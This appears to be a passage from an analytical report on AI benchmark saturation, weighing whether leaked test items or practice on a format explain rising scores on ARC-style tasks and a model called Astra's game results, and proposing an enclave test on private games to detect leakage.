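Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that private benchmarks saturate about as fast as public ones. If leaked items were the main reason scores reach the ceiling, hiding the items should slow the rise, so the finding is evidence against direct leakage as the usual cause. But the comparison is observational, since organisers decide which tests to hide. If they mostly hide the tests that developers care about most, secrecy could slow saturation slightly without the effect showing up in the comparison.

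Real progress would raise scores on both kinds of test at the same rate, but so would practice on the format, which secrecy doesn't prevent. The ARC series is consistent with either. In May 2025, o3 scored 53 per cent on the semi-private tasks of the first version and 3 per cent on those of the second. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a search program that had reached 72.9 per cent on the second version by February 2026. The third version appeared a month later, and the leading models scored below 1 per cent on it. Each new version was also harder or different in kind, so the drops don't prove that the earlier scores failed to reflect real progress, but they do show that a high score on one format was a poor guide to performance on the next.

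Astra's results are some evidence that the games themselves didn't leak. Its score fell 37 points when it had to rely on its own notes. A memorised solution would be stored in the model's weights, where no harness could discard it, so the drop suggests Astra was working out most of the games as it played. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that had memorised a solution would still have to keep track of its position in the game.

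With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize treats this as a sign of efficient learning, but a player who already knew the rules would also save moves by not exploring. The Foundation has estimated the fewest moves a level takes for someone who already understands it, so levels where Astra played close to that minimum from its first move would be worth checking for prior knowledge.

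A stronger check would be to run Astra on the 55 fully private games, inside an enclave so that OpenAI didn't receive them. If scores vary between games with a standard deviation of 40 points, comparing the results with those on the semi-private games would reliably detect a gap of about 21 points or more. That would be enough to reveal a leak that accounted for most of the rise since March. Equal scores wouldn't rule out practice as an explanation for the rise. To separate practice from general progress, another studio would have to build games in a form that no developer had yet trained on.
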